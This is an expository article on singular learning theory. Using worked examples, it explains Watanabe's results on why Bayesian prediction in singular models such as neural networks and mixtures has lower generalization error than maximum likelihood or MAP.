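# Maximum likelihood and Bayesian generalization in singular models: Watanabe's results

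## Singular models and four ways to predict from data

Singular learning theory studies statistical models in which different parameters can describe the same probability distribution. Its founder, Sumio Watanabe, proved that when such a model makes Bayesian predictions, by averaging over all the parameters that remain plausible, its error on large samples depends on a geometric number λ, called the real log canonical threshold. Under an ordinary prior, λ is at most half the number of parameters. Predictions from a single parameter, whether the best-fitting or the most probable one, follow a different law, and their error can be much larger.

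Singular models are common and include neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines. Watanabe's *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* gives the rule of thumb that a model with a hierarchical structure, hidden variables or a grammatical rule is generally singular.

### Models, truth and error

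The data are n observations X₁, …, Xₙ, drawn independently from an unknown distribution q, called the true distribution. A statistical model is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w, a list of d real numbers. For a neural network, w lists all the weights.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a distribution p predicts data that come from q:

D(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] dx

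It is the average extra logarithmic loss from forecasting with p instead of q. It is zero if the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The excess loss of a parameter w compares it with the best the model can do,

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [p(x|w₀) / p(x|w)] dx,

where w₀ is any parameter with the smallest possible loss. If the model contains the truth, then K(w) is just the divergence from q to p(x|w). Assume for now that it does. The parameters with K(w) = 0 form the true set. In textbook statistics this set is a single point, and most of what follows comes from dropping that assumption.

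The likelihood of w is the product p(X₁|w)·…·p(Xₙ|w), the probability (or density) of the observed sample under w. A prior φ(w) is a probability density over parameters that the statistician picks before the data arrive, and it need not express real knowledge. The posterior is the product of the prior and the likelihood, rescaled so that it integrates to one. It is high at parameters that fit the data and have a reasonable prior density.

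A prediction method turns the sample into a predicted distribution for the next observation. Its generalization error is the divergence from q to that prediction, averaged over samples of size n. Wei and Lau (2023) point out in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* that the divergence is, up to a constant and a change of sign, the test log-likelihood, which machine learning researchers already report. In the cases of interest, the error shrinks like a constant divided by n. The methods differ in this constant, called the error coefficient.

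### The four predictors

- Maximum likelihood (ML) finds the parameter ŵ with the highest likelihood and predicts p(x|ŵ).
- Maximum a posteriori (MAP) does the same with the parameter of highest posterior density.
- A Gibbs draw picks one parameter at random from the posterior and predicts with that.
- The Bayes predictive distribution is the average of p(x|w) over the whole posterior.

ML, MAP and Gibbs each predict with a single parameter value, so their predictive distributions always belong to the model. The Bayes predictive distribution averages over parameter values and usually falls outside the model. For example, the equal-weight average of two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −1 and 1, has variance 2 and is not normal.

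Averaging distributions is different from averaging parameters. In the model y = abx + noise, the parameters (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both describe the line y = x. Averaging the parameters gives (0, 0), which describes the flat line y = 0, while averaging the distributions gives y = x again because the two distributions are identical.

MAP uses the prior, which makes it easy to mistake for a Bayesian method, but it predicts from only the parameter at the posterior's peak. The prediction is the same whether that peak is narrow or broad, and in singular models the peak's breadth is the information one wants to keep.

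### The regular case, where the choice hardly matters

A model is regular if its best parameter w₀ is unique and its Fisher information matrix there is invertible. The Fisher information matrix I(w) is the average of the outer product of the gradient of log p(x|w) with itself, and it measures how fast the distribution changes as w moves in each direction. At w₀ it equals the matrix of second derivatives of K, so near w₀

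K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ I (w − w₀),

a bowl with one lowest point.

In classical theory, the ML estimate ŵ is approximately normally distributed around w₀ with covariance I⁻¹/n for large n. Under the quadratic approximation to the loss, the average excess loss is therefore half the trace of I·I⁻¹/n, which is d/(2n). The estimate varies more in directions where the loss curves less, and these two effects cancel exactly, so each parameter contributes 1/(2n) whatever the curvature.

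MAP gives the same leading term. A smooth prior moves the peak by order 1/n, which is much smaller than the estimate's random scatter, of order 1/√n.

According to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024), the Bayesian posterior in a regular model is approximately a normal distribution centred on the ML estimate ŵ. Its covariance is again I⁻¹/n. Bayes prediction averages p(x|w) over this distribution. Because the distribution is symmetric, the first-order changes on either side of ŵ cancel, leaving a correction of order 1/n to the predicted density. The ML prediction already differs from the true density by order 1/√n, so the correction doesn't change the leading term of the error. ML, MAP and Bayes therefore all have error d/(2n) to leading order.

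Estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance 1 shows how close the agreement is. Let the true mean be zero and the prior flat, so that MAP and ML coincide at the sample mean. Their error is exactly 1/(2n). The Bayes predictive distribution is normal around the same sample mean with the slightly larger variance 1 + 1/n, and its error works out to ½ log(1 + 1/n). At n = 100 that is 0.004975 against 0.005. (A Gibbs draw has error 1/n, because its own scatter adds to the scatter of the sample mean.)

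ML and Bayes are also two cases of a method that raises the likelihood to a power β before multiplying it by the prior. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and as β goes to infinity the posterior shrinks onto the ML estimate. In regular models the leading error of the averaged prediction is the same for every β, including the ML limit, but Watanabe notes that it depends strongly on β in singular models.

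### Two small singular models

Two models with one input x, unit Gaussian noise and just two parameters are enough to show what goes wrong:

y = a·b·x + noise

y = a·tanh(b·x) + noise

The second is a neural network with one hidden unit. The true output is zero, so the data are pure noise. The input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the parameters a and b range over a bounded region around the origin.

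With unit Gaussian noise, the excess loss is half the mean squared difference between the model's output and the true output. For the product model, this is K(a, b) = a²b²/6. For the tanh model, Wei and Lau follow an example in Watanabe's 2018 textbook and write it as ½·a²b²·K₀(b), where K₀(b) is the average of (tanh(bx)/b)² over the inputs. K₀ is always positive and tends to 1/3 as b goes to zero, so the two losses agree near the origin. Both are zero exactly where ab = 0, so the true set is the two coordinate axes, and the singular point is where they meet.

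The Fisher matrix is singular, so it has no inverse, at every point of the cross. Its entries come from the derivatives of the output with respect to a and b, which for the tanh model are tanh(bx) and a·x·(1 − tanh²(bx)). When a = 0, the derivative in b is zero, because a hidden unit with zero outgoing weight has no effect on the output, whatever its incoming weight. The derivative in a is zero when b = 0. At the origin both derivatives are zero, and so is the whole matrix. The covariance I⁻¹/n used in the regular argument therefore does not exist at any true parameter.

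The product model is degenerate in a stronger sense than the tanh model, whose matrix is invertible away from the cross. The product model's derivatives are bx and ax, so the determinant of its matrix is proportional to b²a² − (ab)², which is zero everywhere. Only the product ab affects the output, so doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged.

At a point on an arm of the cross away from the centre, the loss K is a trough, flat along the arm and quadratic across it. At the centre, every second derivative is zero. The loss grows as a⁴ along the diagonal a = b and is flat along the axes. No quadratic bowl has this shape, so no normal distribution can approximate the resulting posterior. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the same loss without the constant, a²b² on a square, as the simplest contrast to the regular bowl.

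The product model can only produce straight lines through the origin, so in effect it has one adjustable number, the slope. The tanh model produces curves whose shape depends on b. This difference matters for ML because, even when a is very small, each value of b gives a differently shaped curve to fit to the noise.

### Spare units and spare components

Larger models are singular for the same reason, usually because they are bigger than the truth requires. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) goes through the cases for a network whose output is a weighted sum of tanh units, each with an incoming weight vector w and an outgoing weight v. If either v or w is zero for some unit, the other can take any value without changing the output. If two units have the same w, their outgoing weights can also vary without changing the output, as long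 as their sum stays the same. A network with one unit too many can represent the truth in all of these ways, so its true set consists of several intersecting surfaces.

Mixtures behave alike. Fit a mixture of two unit-variance normal distributions, with weights v and 1 − v and means μ₁ and μ₂, to data from a single one with mean μ₀. Three lines in the three-dimensional parameter space give exactly the right answer:

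- μ₁ = μ₂ = μ₀, with v free
- v = 0 and μ₂ = μ₀, with μ₁ free
- v = 1 and μ₁ = μ₀, with μ₂ free

Some networks are singular even without redundant units. Murfet, Wei and colleagues show in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) that the Fisher matrix is degenerate at all nontrivial weights in feedforward networks of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). One source of this degeneracy is the same symmetry as in the product model: scaling up a unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor does not change the network's output.

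The definition of a singular model varies slightly. Murfet and colleagues classify a model by itself, calling it regular only if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is invertible at every parameter. Watanabe's papers classify a model relative to a true distribution, looking only at the parameters that best approximate it. Under Watanabe's convention, the tanh model is singular for a true output of zero but can be regular for a true output of tanh(x), provided the allowed region excludes the mirror-image parameter (−1, −1). This convention is more useful for error rates, because they depend on the true distribution.

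### How the problem came to light

Statisticians first met the difficulty in mixture models. According to Amari and colleagues, Hotelling and Weyl remarked on the odd behaviour of the likelihood ratio in these models as early as 1939. In 1985 Hartigan suggested that the statistic keeps growing with the sample size n, roughly like log log n, whereas in a regular model it would have a stable distribution with a fixed mean.

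Neural network researchers met this problem in practice. In 1993 Hagiwara, Toda and Usui tried to choose the size of a network with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter to the training error. AIC worked poorly, and they traced the failure to the singular structure of the model. The derivation of AIC assumes a normally distributed ML estimate. Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*, points out a similar gap in the justification of the Bayesian information criterion. The classical derivation needs an invertible Fisher matrix, so it fails once a network has too many hidden units. Rynkiewicz then proved by other means that such a criterion can still find the right number of hidden units if the parameters stay within a suitable bounded set.

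Watanabe brought in algebraic geometry, which has tools for such crossings. In *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe (1999) proved a formula for the free energy, which is minus the log of the marginal likelihood. The free energy minus the true distribution's total logarithmic loss on the same sample grows like a rational number times log n, with a smaller correction. Twice that number equals the parameter count in regular models but is less than the parameter count in neural networks. In *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, Watanabe concluded from this that, with a prior that is positive everywhere, Bayesian generalization error is smaller in singular models than in regular ones.

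Watanabe (2009) presented the full theory in the book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Its introduction explains that the learning process of singular models had been hard to study because no mathematical theory for them existed. Section 6.3 covers Bayesian estimation, and section 6.4 covers ML and MAP. Later work routinely cites the ranking of the methods. For example, *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) builds on the smaller Bayesian error as an established result.

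## Why the volume of good parameters sets the Bayesian error

The error of Bayesian prediction depends on how much of the parameter space predicts almost as well as the truth, and on how fast that amount shrinks as the standard gets stricter. The link is the marginal likelihood,

Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) p(X₁|w)·…·p(Xₙ|w) dw.

By the definition of the posterior, the Bayes predictive density of the next observation equals Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ. Take minus the logarithm, subtract the true distribution's own loss on that observation, and average over samples. The result is

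average error after n observations = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ],

where Fₙ is the free energy in excess of the true distribution's total loss on the sample. This identity is exact for every n and every model. If Fₙ grows like λ log n, one would expect the error to shrink like λ/n.

### From free energy to volume

Dividing Zₙ by the true density of the sample turns the integrand into φ(w) exp(−nKₙ(w)), where Kₙ(w) is the sample average of log [q(Xᵢ)/p(Xᵢ|w)]. For large n this average is close to K(w), so we replace Kₙ with K. The factor exp(−nK(w)) is near 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and near 0 where K(w) is well above 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), where the volume V(ε) is the prior probability that K(w) < ε.

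For small ε this volume follows a general law, which Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives from algebraic geometry:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Setting ε = 1/n and taking minus the logarithm gives

Fₙ ≈ λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant,

and the increase from n to n + 1 gives

error ≈ λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n).

In a regular model, the good region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the classical error d/(2n).

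Each new observation shrinks the remaining volume of good parameters by a factor of about (1 + 1/n)^λ. The logarithm of this factor is about λ/n, which is the Bayesian error. If the volume shrinks slowly, the posterior already predicted the new observation well.

### Two volumes on the unit square

If the prior is uniform on the square where a and b both run from 0 to 1, then in the regular case K = a² + b² the good region is a quarter disc of radius √ε, so V(ε) = πε/4.

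For K = a²b², the condition is ab < √ε. If a is below √ε, every b qualifies. For larger a, b must stay below √ε/a. Adding the two parts gives

V(ε) = √ε + ∫ (√ε/a) da = √ε·(1 + ½ log 1/ε),

with the integral running from √ε to 1. So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, against λ = 1 and m = 1 for the bowl.

| ε | Volume for a²b² | Volume for a² + b² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.0079 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.000079 | 714 |
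| 0.000001 | 0.0079 | 0.00000079 | about 10,000 |

Around a piece of one arm away from the crossing, the good region is a strip with width proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2. The strip widens towards the crossing, and this widening produces the logarithmic factor.

Both running examples have these values. The constant 1/6 in the product model's loss only rescales ε. The factor ½K₀(b) in the tanh model's loss stays between two positive constants on a bounded region, so it changes the volume by at most a constant factor. Bayes prediction in either two-parameter model therefore has error 1/(2n) to leading order, the same as a regular model with one parameter. The error approaches this form slowly, since at n = 10,000 the correction 1/log n is still 0.11, compared with λ = 0.5.

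A mixture can have the same geometry. *Illustrating Watanabe's Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* studies a mixture of a standard normal distribution, with weight 1 − a, and a normal distribution centred at μ, with weight a. When the data are standard normal, K is approximately ½a²μ² near the origin, and again λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

### Resolution of singularities

The volume is easy to find when K is a product of powers. With a single coordinate u, the condition u^(2k) < ε means u < ε^(1/(2k)). If the prior density behaves like u^h near zero, the volume is proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). With several coordinates multiplied together, the smallest of these exponents dominates, and each further coordinate that ties for smallest adds a factor of log 1/ε. Hence

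λ = min (h + 1)/(2k),

and m is the number of coordinates that reach the minimum. For a²b² both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2 without any integration.

Most losses are not products of powers in the original parameters w, but a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 implies that any analytic K (one that equals its power series near each point) becomes a product of even powers in suitable new coordinates u, where w = g(u). The prior density times the Jacobian of g, the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume, also becomes a product of powers times a positive function. This may require several overlapping coordinate systems, called charts. Then λ is the smallest ratio across all charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that have this ratio. Every such change of coordinates gives the same λ and m for a given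 loss.

The basic step is a blow-up, which replaces a point with the set of directions through it. In the bowl K = a² + b², set a = u and b = uv, where v is the slope of the line from the origin. Then K = u²(1 + v²), where the factor 1 + v² is never zero, and the Jacobian is u for positive u. So k = 1, h = 1 and the ratio (h + 1)/(2k) is 1. The chart for steep directions also gives 1, which matches the exponent of ε in the volume πε/4.

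Some singularities need more than one blow-up. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, works through a mixture of two binomial distributions, each counting heads in two coin tosses, when the true coin is fair. Near the point where both coins are fair and equally weighted, a change of variables gives the loss the form x² + y⁴, up to positive factors. The third parameter, the mixing weight, affects only those factors.

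First set y = xv, which gives K = x²(1 + x²v⁴) and finishes that chart. The other chart, x = yv, gives K = y²(v² + y²). This bracket still vanishes at v = y = 0, so one blows up that point too. For positive coordinates the results are:

| Chart | K | Jacobian | (h + 1)/(2k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = xv | x²(1 + x²v⁴) | x | 1 |
| x = y²s | y⁴(s² + 1) | y² | 3/4 |
| x = v²s, y = vs | v⁴s²(1 + s²) | v²s | 3/4 for v, 1 for s |

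So λ = 3/4 and m = 1 at this point, whereas half the parameter count is 3/2. A direct estimate gives the same λ, because x can range up to about ε^(1/2) and y up to about ε^(1/4), and the product of these ranges is about ε^(3/4).

Finding a resolution is hard in general. For models with two parameters and a polynomial loss, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first deterministic algorithm that always finishes with the exact λ. The algorithm plots the exponents of the polynomial as points in the plane and draws the boundary of the convex region above and to the right of them, the Newton polygon. In suitable coordinates, λ is 1/δ, where the diagonal meets the boundary at (δ, δ). For x² + y⁴, the boundary runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4) and meets the diagonal at (4/3, 4/3), so λ is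 again 3/4.

### What the full proof adds, and what it assumes

The volume argument replaced Kₙ with K, and that step needs a defence. The sample loss is

Kₙ(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n)·ξₙ(w),

where ξₙ is a random fluctuation of ordinary size. In the region that matters, where K is about 1/n, both terms are about 1/n, so the noise is as large as the signal. Worse, ξₙ has the form 0/0 on the true set. In the bowl it is proportional to (aZ₁ + bZ₂)/√(a² + b²), with Z₁ and Z₂ random, and this has no single value at the origin because it depends on the direction of approach.

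The blow-up also fixes this, because the direction is now a coordinate. Up to sign, the expression becomes (Z₁ + vZ₂)/√(1 + v²), a smooth function of v. Watanabe's 2022 review shows that in resolved coordinates ξₙ converges to a Gaussian process everywhere, including on the true set. The noise then changes the constant in the free energy but not the λ log n and (m − 1) log log n terms.

Subtracting one free energy from the next is also not a full proof, because a remainder can converge to a constant and still change by more than 1/n at every step, as (−1)ⁿ/√n does. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, therefore gives a separate theorem that n times the average error tends to λ. It needs a further condition, which limits how often extreme observations produce very large log likelihood ratios. The theorem gives only the leading term. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep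 Learning* (2025) includes a finer expansion with the correction −(m − 1)/(n log n).

The theory assumes independent observations, a compact (closed and bounded) parameter set and an analytic loss. Watanabe notes that the loss can also be an analytic function times a positive function. The theory also assumes that the mean of f² is at most a constant times K(w), where f = log [p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)] and K(w) is the mean of f. A parameter with almost no excess loss then gives almost the same distribution as w₀. This bound holds whenever the model is regular or contains the true distribution.

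It can fail when the model is singular and does not contain the truth. Suppose the data are standard normal, and the model allows only normal distributions of variance 1 with means from 1 to 2 or from −2 to −1. The means 1 and −1 are tied for best, so K is zero at both. Their log ratio at a data point x is 2x, which has variance 4. Over a sample of n points, one mean therefore fits better than the other by a random amount of order √n. This is much larger than λ log n when n is large, so the free energy follows a different law.

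All these results hold in the limit as n grows while the model stays fixed. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the classical arguments do not directly apply to models with many more parameters than observations, and develops a finite-sample version.

### Rules for finding λ

According to Watanabe's 2024 review, λ is less than the regular value d/2 if the true set contains a point where the determinant of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) is zero and the prior is positive. Jeffreys' prior doesn't meet this condition because it is zero where the determinant is zero, and under it λ is at least d/2.

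A Hessian with zero determinant lowers λ because the loss K is then flat to second order in some direction. Since K cannot be negative, its third-order term in that direction must vanish too, so K grows at most like a fourth power. If the Hessian has rank r, each of the r ordinary directions contributes 1/2 to λ and each of the d − r flat ones contributes at most 1/4, so λ is at most (d + r)/4. The loss x² + y⁴ reaches this bound with r = 1, and a²b² reaches it at the centre of the cross with r = 0.

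For losses that depend on separate groups of parameters, with independent priors, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, give the rules with their multiplicities:

- For a sum K₁ + K₂, add the two values of λ. The multiplicity is m₁ + m₂ − 1.
- For a product K₁·K₂, take the smaller λ with its multiplicity. If the two are equal, add the multiplicities.

Since a² and b² each have λ = 1/2 and m = 1, these rules reproduce both results on the unit square. For a whole model, λ is the smallest value at any point of the true set, and m is the largest multiplicity among the points with that λ. The most degenerate true parameters therefore set the error, even if they are a tiny part of the true set.

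The learning coefficient λ depends on the geometry of the parameter space, which can differ from the geometry of the set of functions the model represents. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) shows this for networks whose activation is a power. The network y = b(ax)² represents only multiples of x², which form a straight line of functions with no singular point. Yet at the zero function the loss is proportional to a⁴b², and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4. In larger networks, the set of functions can cross itself without lowering λ, because each parameter lies on only one of the crossing sheets. In one example with three families of true parameters, λ is 4, half the eight dimensions that remain after removing the network's symmetries.

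### Known values

Researchers have found λ, or an upper bound on it, for mixtures of normal, Poisson and multinomial distributions, hidden Markov models, Boltzmann machines, matrix factorization, latent Dirichlet allocation (a model of topics in documents) and several kinds of neural network. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) adds factor analysis to this list. For other models, one can estimate λ by sampling from a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. The average of nKₙ(w) over that posterior is about λ log n.

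Reduced-rank regression, the matrix version of the product model, has an exact formula due to Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe. The model multiplies an input by BA, where A has size H×N and B has size M×H. If the true matrix has rank ρ, then

λ = ½ min [(M + N)ρ − ρ² + s(M − ρ) + (N − ρ − s)(H − ρ − s)],

where s runs over the whole numbers from 0 to min(N, H) − ρ. With M = N = 10 and H = 5 there are 100 parameters, so d/2 is 50. If the true matrix has the full rank of 5, λ is 37.5. If it is zero, λ is 22. The simpler the truth, the smaller the error of the same model.

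Ferry and colleagues apply this formula to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large network by adding a trainable product BA to a frozen weight matrix. They treat the network's response to the update as linear. If the data can distinguish all the relevant low-rank updates, λ has the value above. If the rest of the network keeps some updates from affecting the output, the true set grows and the formula can fail. The smallest λ may then occur at a parameter whose product BA differs in rank from the true update.

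*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer. Consider a network with one input, one output and H tanh units, where the true output is zero. The bound on 2λ is the number of terms of 1 + 3 + 5 + … needed to reach H, the number of incoming weights. The terms are the powers that appear in the Taylor series of tanh. If the last term would take the sum past H, only the fraction that fits is counted. The count is also limited to H, the number of outgoing weights. With a single input, the bound equals the exact value. When H = 1, one term is enough, so λ = 1/2, as in the tanh example. When H = 100, ten terms are needed, because 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, so λ = 5. That network has 200 parameters, and a regular model of the same size would have λ = 100.

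When the gap grows in this way, training more weights can reduce the error. In *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, Watanabe (2026) compares two ways of training a wide tanh network when the true output is zero. If the input weights stay at random values and only the output weights are trained, the model is regular and its error is HN/(2n) for H hidden units, N outputs and n observations. If both layers are trained, the model is singular. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the error is about 500,000/n when only the output weights are trained and at most about 13,737/n when both layers are, even though training both doubles the number of trained parameters. The comparison assumes many more observations than hidden units. With a single output and many inputs, the upper bound for the singular model is no longer below the regular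 model's error, so it doesn't show which model has the lower error.

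## Why choosing a single parameter does worse

A large region of good parameters helps Bayesian prediction because the posterior averages over it. Maximum likelihood instead picks the one parameter in that region that best fits the noise in the sample. It can fit more noise when the model can depart from the truth in more directions.

### Fitting noise in the best direction

Amari and colleagues, following Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat, describe each distribution near the truth by a direction ω and a distance r. At r = 0, every ω gives the true distribution. They scale r so that the Fisher information along every direction is 1, which makes the excess loss ½r² for small r.

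Each direction has a noise score

Y(ω) = (1/√n)·[v(X₁, ω) + … + v(Xₙ, ω)],

where v(x, ω) is the derivative of the log likelihood of x with respect to r, taken at the truth. For large n each score is close to a standard normal variable, and similar directions have strongly correlated scores. Moving a distance r in direction ω changes the log likelihood of the sample, relative to the truth, by about

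√n·r·Y(ω) − ½n·r².

The best distance is r = Y(ω)/√n, and the gain there is ½Y(ω)². ML therefore takes the direction with the largest Y². All of this gain comes from noise, so the true loss goes up by ½r² = Y²/(2n). On average over samples,

ML generalization error ≈ E[max Y(ω)²]/(2n)

ML training error ≈ −E[max Y(ω)²]/(2n).

The minus sign means that the ML fit has a lower loss than the true distribution on the sample, by the same amount that its loss is higher on new data. Where the model extends from the truth on only one side, a negative score can't improve the fit, so it counts as zero.

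In a regular model with d parameters, the scores are the projections of one d-dimensional standard normal vector onto all unit vectors, so the largest score is the length of that vector. The squared length averages d, which gives the classical value d/(2n).

Watanabe's version uses the resolved coordinates u. For regression, *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2009) shows that the log likelihood ratio of truth to model becomes n·u^(2k) − √n·u^k·ξ(u), where ξ is the random fluctuation from the previous section. With unit noise variance, ξ has variance 2 on the true set. Minimizing over u^k leaves an excess loss of ξ²/(4n), which is again Y²/(2n), with Y = ξ/√2. Watanabe's 2009 book has a theorem of the same form, which Murfet and colleagues report as an error of C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a Gaussian process and differs between ML and MAP.

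### The cone model

Amari and colleagues work out both errors in a model simple enough to solve. Each observation is a point in d + 2 dimensions, normal with identity covariance, and its mean lies on a double cone:

mean = r·a(ω), with a(ω) = (1, cω)/√(1 + c²).

Here ω is a point on a d-dimensional unit sphere, so the model has d + 1 parameters. The constant c sets the shape, from a needle when c is small to a pair of nearly flat sheets when c is large. The true mean is zero, which is the apex, and ω has no effect there.

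The noise score is Y(ω) = a(ω)·Z, where Z is √n times the sample mean, a standard normal vector. ML points the cone's edge as close to Z as it can. For large d,

E[max Y²] ≈ [1 + 2c·√(2d/π) + c²(d + 1)]/(1 + c²).

With d = 100 the error coefficients are:

| Cone shape c | ML | Bayes, uniform prior | Bayes, Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 29.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 50.8 | 0.5 | 50.5 |

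Under a uniform prior, the Bayes coefficient is 1/2 for every d and every c. This follows from the volume argument, since the loss ½r² does not depend on ω. The direct calculation by Amari and colleagues also shows how averaging over directions reduces the noise. For a fixed direction, the posterior for r is centred on Y(ω)/√n, so √n times the predicted mean is the vector Y(ω)a(ω). The Bayes coefficient is half the average squared length of a weighted average of these vectors, with weights proportional to exp(½Y(ω)²). The vectors partly cancel because they point in different directions, whereas ML estimation uses only the longest one.

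The weights favour directions that fit the noise well, but such directions are rare. When d = 100, those within 60 degrees of the best ω occupy less than a ten-millionth of the sphere. At c = 1, their likelihood is higher, but usually by far too little to offset their rarity.

The value 1/2 is exact. Write S(Z) for the integral of exp(½Y(ω)²) over the sphere, so that the weighted average is the gradient ∇log S. Because a(ω) has length 1, the sum of the second derivatives of S is ΔS = S + Z·∇S. Integration by parts for a normal vector gives

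E[Z·∇log S] = E[ΔS/S] − E|∇log S|².

Substituting for ΔS leaves E|∇log S|² = 1, and half of that is the coefficient. (The published proof ends with 1/n, a misprint for the 1/(2n) in the theorem.)

Amari and colleagues call this result surprising and attribute it to the prior. A uniform prior on r and ω is far from uniform over distributions. It gives every distance r from the apex the same weight, but the part of the cone at that distance has an area proportional to r^d, so the prior density is higher for distributions near the apex.

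Jeffreys' prior, proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, spreads evenly over the cone's surface. In r and ω, its density is proportional to |r|^d, so it vanishes at the apex. The rule (h + 1)/(2k), with h = d and k = 1, gives λ = (d + 1)/2, or 50.5. Under this prior, Bayes does worse than ML at c = 1 and much worse at c = 0.1. Averaging helps only if the prior puts enough probability near the truth. Watanabe concluded in 2000 that Jeffreys' prior is useful for selecting among singular models but not for generalization.

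### The same λ with different ML errors

The two running examples, y = abx and y = a·tanh(bx) with a true output of zero, both have λ = 1/2, but their ML errors differ.

In the product model, the possible functions form a smooth line through the true function. There is a single noise score up to sign, so E[max Y²] = 1 and the ML coefficient is 1/2, the same as for Bayes. Many parameter values give the same slope, but this does not hurt ML because they all make the same prediction. Bayes still does slightly better because of the lower-order term −1/(n log n).

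In the tanh model each b has its own score Y(b). The scores are not perfectly correlated, so the largest square averages more than 1 and the ML coefficient, which is half this average, exceeds 1/2. Two extreme shapes give a lower bound. For b near zero the curve is a straight line, and for very large b it is almost constant over the inputs from 0 to 1. Their scores have correlation √3/2. The larger of two squared standard normal variables with correlation ρ averages 1 + (2/π)√(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.32 here, so the ML coefficient is at least about 0.66 if b can be large.

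The gap between ML and Bayes grows with the number of inputs. Amari and colleagues study one tanh unit with several inputs, fixing the length of its incoming weight vector and letting its direction vary. The Bayes coefficient under a uniform prior is again 1/2 for any number of inputs. The ML coefficient is half the average of the largest squared score over all directions.

Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) proves that if the posterior raises the likelihood to a power β, the coefficient of the averaged prediction is (λ − ν)/β + ν. The singular fluctuation ν measures how much the log likelihood of a data point varies across the posterior, and it can depend on β. In the ML limit of infinite β, λ drops out here too, leaving only ν.

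### A linear network with one hidden unit

A linear network shows how large the difference can be. The network has 50 inputs, one hidden unit and 50 outputs, so it multiplies the input by a matrix baᵀ of rank at most one. The true matrix is zero, the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, and the noise has unit variance.

Without the rank restriction, the least-squares estimate would be Z/√n, where Z is a 50×50 matrix of nearly independent standard normal entries. A direction in the restricted model is a pair of unit vectors p and q, and its noise score is pᵀZq. The maximum score over all pairs is the largest singular value of Z. Its square averages about 187, so the ML coefficient is about 93.

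The formula for reduced-rank regression in the previous section gives λ = 25 when the true matrix is zero. If the true matrix has rank one, the network's functions near it form a smooth family with 99 dimensions (100 parameters, less one for the free scaling between a and b). Both methods then have coefficient 49.5.

| True matrix | Bayes | ML |
|---|---|---|
| Rank one | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Zero | 25 | about 93 |

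In large square networks of this kind, with N inputs and N outputs, the error coefficient is close to N for both methods when the true matrix has rank one. When the true matrix is zero, the coefficient falls to about N/2 for Bayes but rises to about 2N for ML. ML does worse at zero because it can choose the directions of both a and b to fit the noise, whereas a rank-one truth approximately fixes those directions and the noise can only perturb them.

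Amari and colleagues note that Fukumizu had already used a linear model in 1999 to indicate that the error at a singularity differs from the regular value. The example also shows why AIC fails for such networks. AIC adds d/n, here 100/n, to the training error, but the actual gap between ML's training and generalization errors is about 187/n.

### Why MAP is no cure

MAP maximizes the log likelihood plus the log prior density. In a regular model, the likelihood eventually outweighs the prior. In a singular model, this happens only in directions that lead away from the true set. Along the true set, the best log likelihood varies by ½Y(ω)², which does not grow with n, so the prior continues to affect which parameter MAP chooses.

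The tanh model shows this directly. With a normal prior of standard deviation s on both parameters, MAP chooses b by maximizing approximately

½Y(b)² − b²/(2s²).

Both terms are as large at a million observations as at a thousand. Amari and colleagues write that the influence of a smooth prior fades and that MAP approaches ML. This holds for the predicted distribution, which converges to the truth under either method, but the error coefficients can still differ.

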